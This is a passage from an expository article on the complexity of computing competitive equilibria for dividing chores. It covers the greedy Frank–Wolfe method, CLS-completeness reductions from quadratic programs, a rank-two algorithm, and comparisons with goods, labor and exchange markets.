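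Let us check this when a, b and c each pay 2/3. Agent 1 earns most per unit of disutility from a and c, and agent 2 from b and c, so $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 2/3$. Change the payments by small amounts $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_c$ that add up to zero. Then $\beta_1$ changes by $\max(v_a, v_c)$ and $\beta_2$ by $\max(v_b, v_c)$. A maximum is never smaller than a weighted average, so

$$\max(v_a, v_c) + \max(v_b, v_c) \;\geq\; \Bigl(\tfrac23v_a + \tfrac13v_c\Bigr) + \Bigl(\tfrac23v_b + \tfrac13v_c\Bigr) = \tfrac23(v_a+v_b+v_c) = 0.$$

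$\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ start out equal and their sum cannot fall, so $\Psi$ cannot rise to first order, and the payments are competitive. The weights 2/3 and 1/3 are the amounts each agent earns from their two chores in this equilibrium.

The payments 1/2, 1 and 1/2 also pass the test, but the product of expected disutilities does not have a local maximum there. If chore b pays $s$ more and the other two chores each pay $s/2$ less, the product is $2/(1-s^2)$, which has zero slope at $s = 0$ and increases as $s$ moves away from 0 in either direction.

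### The greedy method

The logarithms make the objective a convex function of the $\beta_i$, so it lies above its tangent planes. If we move to a point where the tangent plane is higher, the objective rises at least as much as the plane does. There is no need for small steps. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore use a greedy version of the *Frank–Wolfe method*, which jumps straight to the feasible point where the tangent plane is highest. Each step solves a linear program:

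$$\text{minimize}\quad \sum_i B_i\,\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_i^{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose the payments for a, b and c start at 0.5, 1.1 and 0.4, so $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 1.1$. The linear program changes the payments to 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, with $\beta_1 = 0.4$ and $\beta_2 = 1.2$, which lowers the sum $\beta_1/0.5 + \beta_2/1.1$ from 2 to about 1.89. The next linear program finds no improvement, so the method stops at the equilibrium in which agent 2 does five sixths of b.

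Every step can end at a corner of the feasible region. There are finitely many corners, and the objective keeps rising, so the method eventually finds an exact equilibrium. But the number of corners can be exponential, and a guarantee of speed needs another argument. With equal earning requirements, let $r_i$ be the factor by which $\beta_i$ changes in a step. The linear program ensures that the $r_i$ add up to at most $n$, so $\Psi$ rises by

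$$-\sum_i\log r_i \;\geq\; \sum_i(r_i - 1 - \log r_i).$$

No term on the right is negative, and for small changes each is about $(r_i-1)^2/2$. Since $\Psi$ is bounded above, only a limited number of steps can change any $\beta_i$ by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. The linear program gives an allocation in which person $i$ earns about $r_i$ times their requirement. So once a step changes every $\beta_i$ by less than a fraction $\varepsilon$, we have an approximate equilibrium.

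The table compares the resulting bound with the bounds for two earlier methods. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Number of steps | Problem solved in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior-point | $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ | convex quadratic program |
| Combinatorial | $nm/\varepsilon^2$ | flow problem with a convex objective |
| Greedy Frank–Wolfe | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | linear program |

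For 300 people and an error of 1%, $n/\varepsilon^2$ is three million, but the greedy method is far quicker in practice. Chaudhury and colleagues tested it on 3,500 random markets with up to 300 people and 300 chores, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. It solved all of them to within one part in a million, usually in 10 to 30 steps and less than a minute. They also solved markets with 100 people and up to 1,000 chores, and others based on reviewers' bids for papers at a computer science conference. The exterior-point method needed a similar number of steps when it worked, but rounding errors often made it fail, and for some kinds of random market it failed on every large one.

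With hundreds of people and chores, solving a linear program at each step still takes a lot of computation. In *Computing Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, Chen, Jiang and So (2024) estimate that standard software needs up to about $(nm)^{3.5}$ operations to solve a subproblem, and they develop a method whose steps take less computation. The method's error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, but Kroer and colleagues point out that this factor depends on the market and that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

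### A good approximation can be far from any equilibrium

For goods, Orlin could turn a sufficiently accurate approximation into the exact answer. This is harder for chores, because an approximate equilibrium may not be close to an exact one. In a numerical version of an example from Chaudhury and colleagues, agent 1 has disutilities of 1 and 100 for two chores, and agent 2 has 0.99 and 1.01.

The only exact equilibrium pays about 0.02 for the first chore and 1.98 for the second. Agent 1 does all of the first chore and 49.5% of the second, which gives agents 1 and 2 disutilities of 50.5 and 0.51. Suppose instead that the payments are 0.99 and 1.01, agent 1 does the first chore, and agent 2 does the second. Each agent then does the chore with the least disutility per unit of pay, and their earnings are within 1% of the required amount. Their disutilities are 1 and 1.01.

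Most people would surely prefer the approximate division. Agent 2 would be slightly happier with agent 1's chore, but removing this envy adds 49.5 units to agent 1's disutility and reduces agent 2's by only half a unit. Someone dividing chores may therefore lose little by not finding the exact equilibrium.

### Turning a quadratic program into a market

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues and Kroer and colleagues independently proved that finding an exact equilibrium for linear chores is CLS-complete. Both proofs start from a quadratic function of several variables,

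$$Q(x) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_ix_j + \sum_i c_ix_i, \qquad 0 \leq x_i \leq 1.$$

The problem is to find a point where no small permitted change in a single variable raises $Q$ to first order. For $Q = x^2 - x$ with $0 \le x \le 1$, these points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The problem is easy with one variable, but Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani had already shown that it is CLS-complete when many variables interact. To prove that computing a competitive division of chores is just as hard, we must turn any such $Q$ into a market where every equilibrium gives a solution to the original problem.

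Liu and colleagues do this by making $\Psi$ imitate $Q$.

1. **Write the variables into the payments.** There is one chore for each variable and a reference chore, numbered 0. For a small number $t$, the payment for chore $j$ is $1 + tx_j$ times the payment for the reference chore. If $t = 0.01$ and a chore pays 0.4% more than the reference chore, its variable is 0.4.

2. **Produce logarithms.** Each chore has its own agent, who has a disutility of 1 for that chore and for the reference chore, and $1+t$ for all the others. At the payments in step 1, agents can do no better than their own chore, so agent $j$ contributes the logarithm of its payment to $\Psi$. This includes the term
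$$-\log(1+tx_j) = -tx_j + \tfrac12t^2x_j^2 - \dots$$
When we rescale the payments to the correct total, the linear terms cancel. What remains is approximately
$$\frac{t^2}{2(n+1)}\sum_{j<k}(x_j-x_k)^2,$$
where $n$ is the number of variables and $x_0 = 0$.

3. **Correct the quadratic part.** We can write the quadratic part of any $Q$ as a combination of these squared differences, but usually with other coefficients. So for each pair of chores, we need to subtract a multiple of $\tfrac12\Delta^2$, where $\Delta = \log(p_j/p_k)$ is approximately $t(x_j - x_k)$. New agents cannot supply squares directly, but they can supply absolute values. An agent who minds $j$ and $k$ equally and everything else much more will do whichever pays more, and contributes a multiple of
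$$-\log\max(p_j, p_k) = -\tfrac12\bigl(|\Delta| + \log p_j + \log p_k\bigr).$$
The following identity then replaces a square with an absolute value and another square:
$$-\tfrac12\Delta^2 = -s|\Delta| - \tfrac12(|\Delta|-s)^2 + \tfrac12s^2.$$
We can apply it again to the new square, and so on. If $\Delta$ is between −1 and 1, choosing $s$ as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on halves the range each time. After ten rounds, the slope of the leftover square is at most 1/1024. Each round adds three agents and two chores to the market, and the payments for the new chores pass $|\Delta| - s$ on to the next round.

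4. **Add the linear part.** Raising the earning requirement of agent $j$ by a small $\delta$ adds about $-\delta tx_j$ to $\Psi$. Such adjustments produce the linear part of $Q$ and cancel the unwanted logarithms from step 3. Adjusting the supplies of the chores then balances the total payments with the earning requirements.

Apart from a constant and a small error, $\Psi$ is now a positive multiple of $Q$. At an equilibrium, no small change in the payments raises $\Psi$ to first order, so no permitted change in a variable raises $Q$ by more than the error allows. We can read the solution from the payments as in step 1. An algorithm may return any equilibrium of the market, so Liu and colleagues must also prove that the payments in every equilibrium have the form described in step 1.

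### A proof with flows of money

Kroer and colleagues use the optimality conditions of the people in the market more directly. They first rewrite the quadratic program as minimizing $-\tfrac12\sum_i w_iz_i^2$ subject to constraints of the form $z_j - z_i \leq C_{ij}$. To do this, they approximate a parabola by the cost of a flow through a network due to Disser and Skutella. Every four edges added to the network double the number of straight pieces in the approximation, so 41 edges are enough for 1,024 pieces.

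The market has one agent and one chore for each variable. Agent $i$ has to earn $w_i$, and chore $i$ pays $w_i(1 + \delta z_i)$ for a small number $\delta$. Agent $i$'s disutility is $w_i$ for their own chore and approximately $w_j(1 + \delta C_{ij})$ for chore $j$. To a good approximation, agent $i$ then prefers their own chore as long as $z_j - z_i$ is below the limit $C_{ij}$. When $z_j - z_i$ reaches this limit, agent $i$ is willing to do both chores, and the money they earn from chore $j$ serves as the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

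If $z_i$ is positive, chore $i$ pays more than agent $i$ needs to earn, so other agents must earn the excess. These balances of money are the first-order conditions of the rewritten program. The step that needs the most care is proving that every agent does some of their own chore in every equilibrium.

Both proofs use markets with unequal earning requirements. In the proof by Kroer and colleagues, each requirement is either 1 or $2^k$. Replacing each agent who must earn $2^k$ with $2^k$ identical agents who must each earn 1 would make the requirements equal, but the market would become exponentially larger. The proofs therefore do not directly cover equal requirements, the case that matters most for fair division.

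### What hardness leaves open

CLS-completeness is substantial evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not rule one out. If P equals NP, every problem in CLS has one. A fast algorithm for chores would also solve other problems in CLS, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in congestion games, where the delay on a route depends on how many people use it. Liu and colleagues cite results that derive the hardness of CLS from standard assumptions in cryptography, so such an algorithm would also refute those assumptions.

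The result also concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time, the greedy method must take more than a polynomial number of steps to find an exact equilibrium in some markets. No such market appeared in the 3,500 random tests.

Approximate equilibria can still be computed to moderate accuracy, because the bounds on the number of steps grow only as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the error $\varepsilon$. An error of 1% is achievable, but each further correct digit multiplies the bound by 100. For goods, the number of steps grows only with the number of digits. Kroer and colleagues show that this is unlikely to be possible for all disutilities, because finding equilibrium payments to a specified number of digits is CLS-complete even for a family of convex disutilities with constant elasticity of substitution.

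If people care only about how long each chore takes and how dirty it is, but weigh these differently, the table of disutilities has *rank* at most two, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. Tables with two people or two chores also have rank at most two. Kroer and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm for this case, which takes about $nm(n+m)$ steps.

The algorithm orders people and chores so that earlier people mind earlier chores relatively less. For each pair of neighboring chores, it picks a person and sets the two payments so that this person is indifferent between the chores. It then lays the payments end to end along a line, does the same with people's earning requirements along the same line, and finds whose section contains each boundary between two chores. That person becomes the new pick for that pair, and the algorithm repeats. The picks only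 move to later people, so they soon stop changing.

In an example from the paper, three people must each earn 1, and their disutilities for three chores are (1, 1, 1), (9, 6, 4) and (7, 4, 2).

| Round | People indifferent at the two boundaries | Payments | Positions of the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.125, 1.125, 0.75 | 1.125, 2.25 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |

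After the third round, the boundaries fall in the sections of persons 2 and 3, who were already chosen. Person 1 does two thirds of the first chore, person 2 does the rest of it and half of the second, and person 3 does everything else. With a third underlying feature, different boundaries can require different orders of people, so the method no longer works.

*Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* studies a labor market in which demand for tasks responds to prices. Users with fixed budgets buy tasks as goods, and workers with earning requirements do them as chores. Finding an equilibrium is surprisingly easier than in the chore market. There is a polynomial-time algorithm, which is strongly polynomial if all budgets and earning requirements are 1, and the set of equilibrium prices is convex.

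The difference is that nobody fixes in advance how much of each task people must do. In the ordinary chore market, raising the payment for a partly undone chore can leave even more of it undone. In the labor market, users spend less on a task when its price rises, so a higher price never widens the gap between what they spend on it and what workers earn from it. This shows that having to complete every chore is part of what makes the problem hard, though it doesn't help a household with a fixed list of chores.

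Liu and colleagues also compare goods and chores in exchange markets. With chores, people start with their own tasks and pay one another to take them over. An equilibrium exists only under extra conditions, and finding even a fairly rough approximation of one is PPAD-hard.

| Market | Utilities or disutilities | Goods | Bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | linear | strongly polynomial | CLS-complete |
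| Fisher | separable piecewise-linear | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Exchange | linear | strongly polynomial | PPAD-hard |
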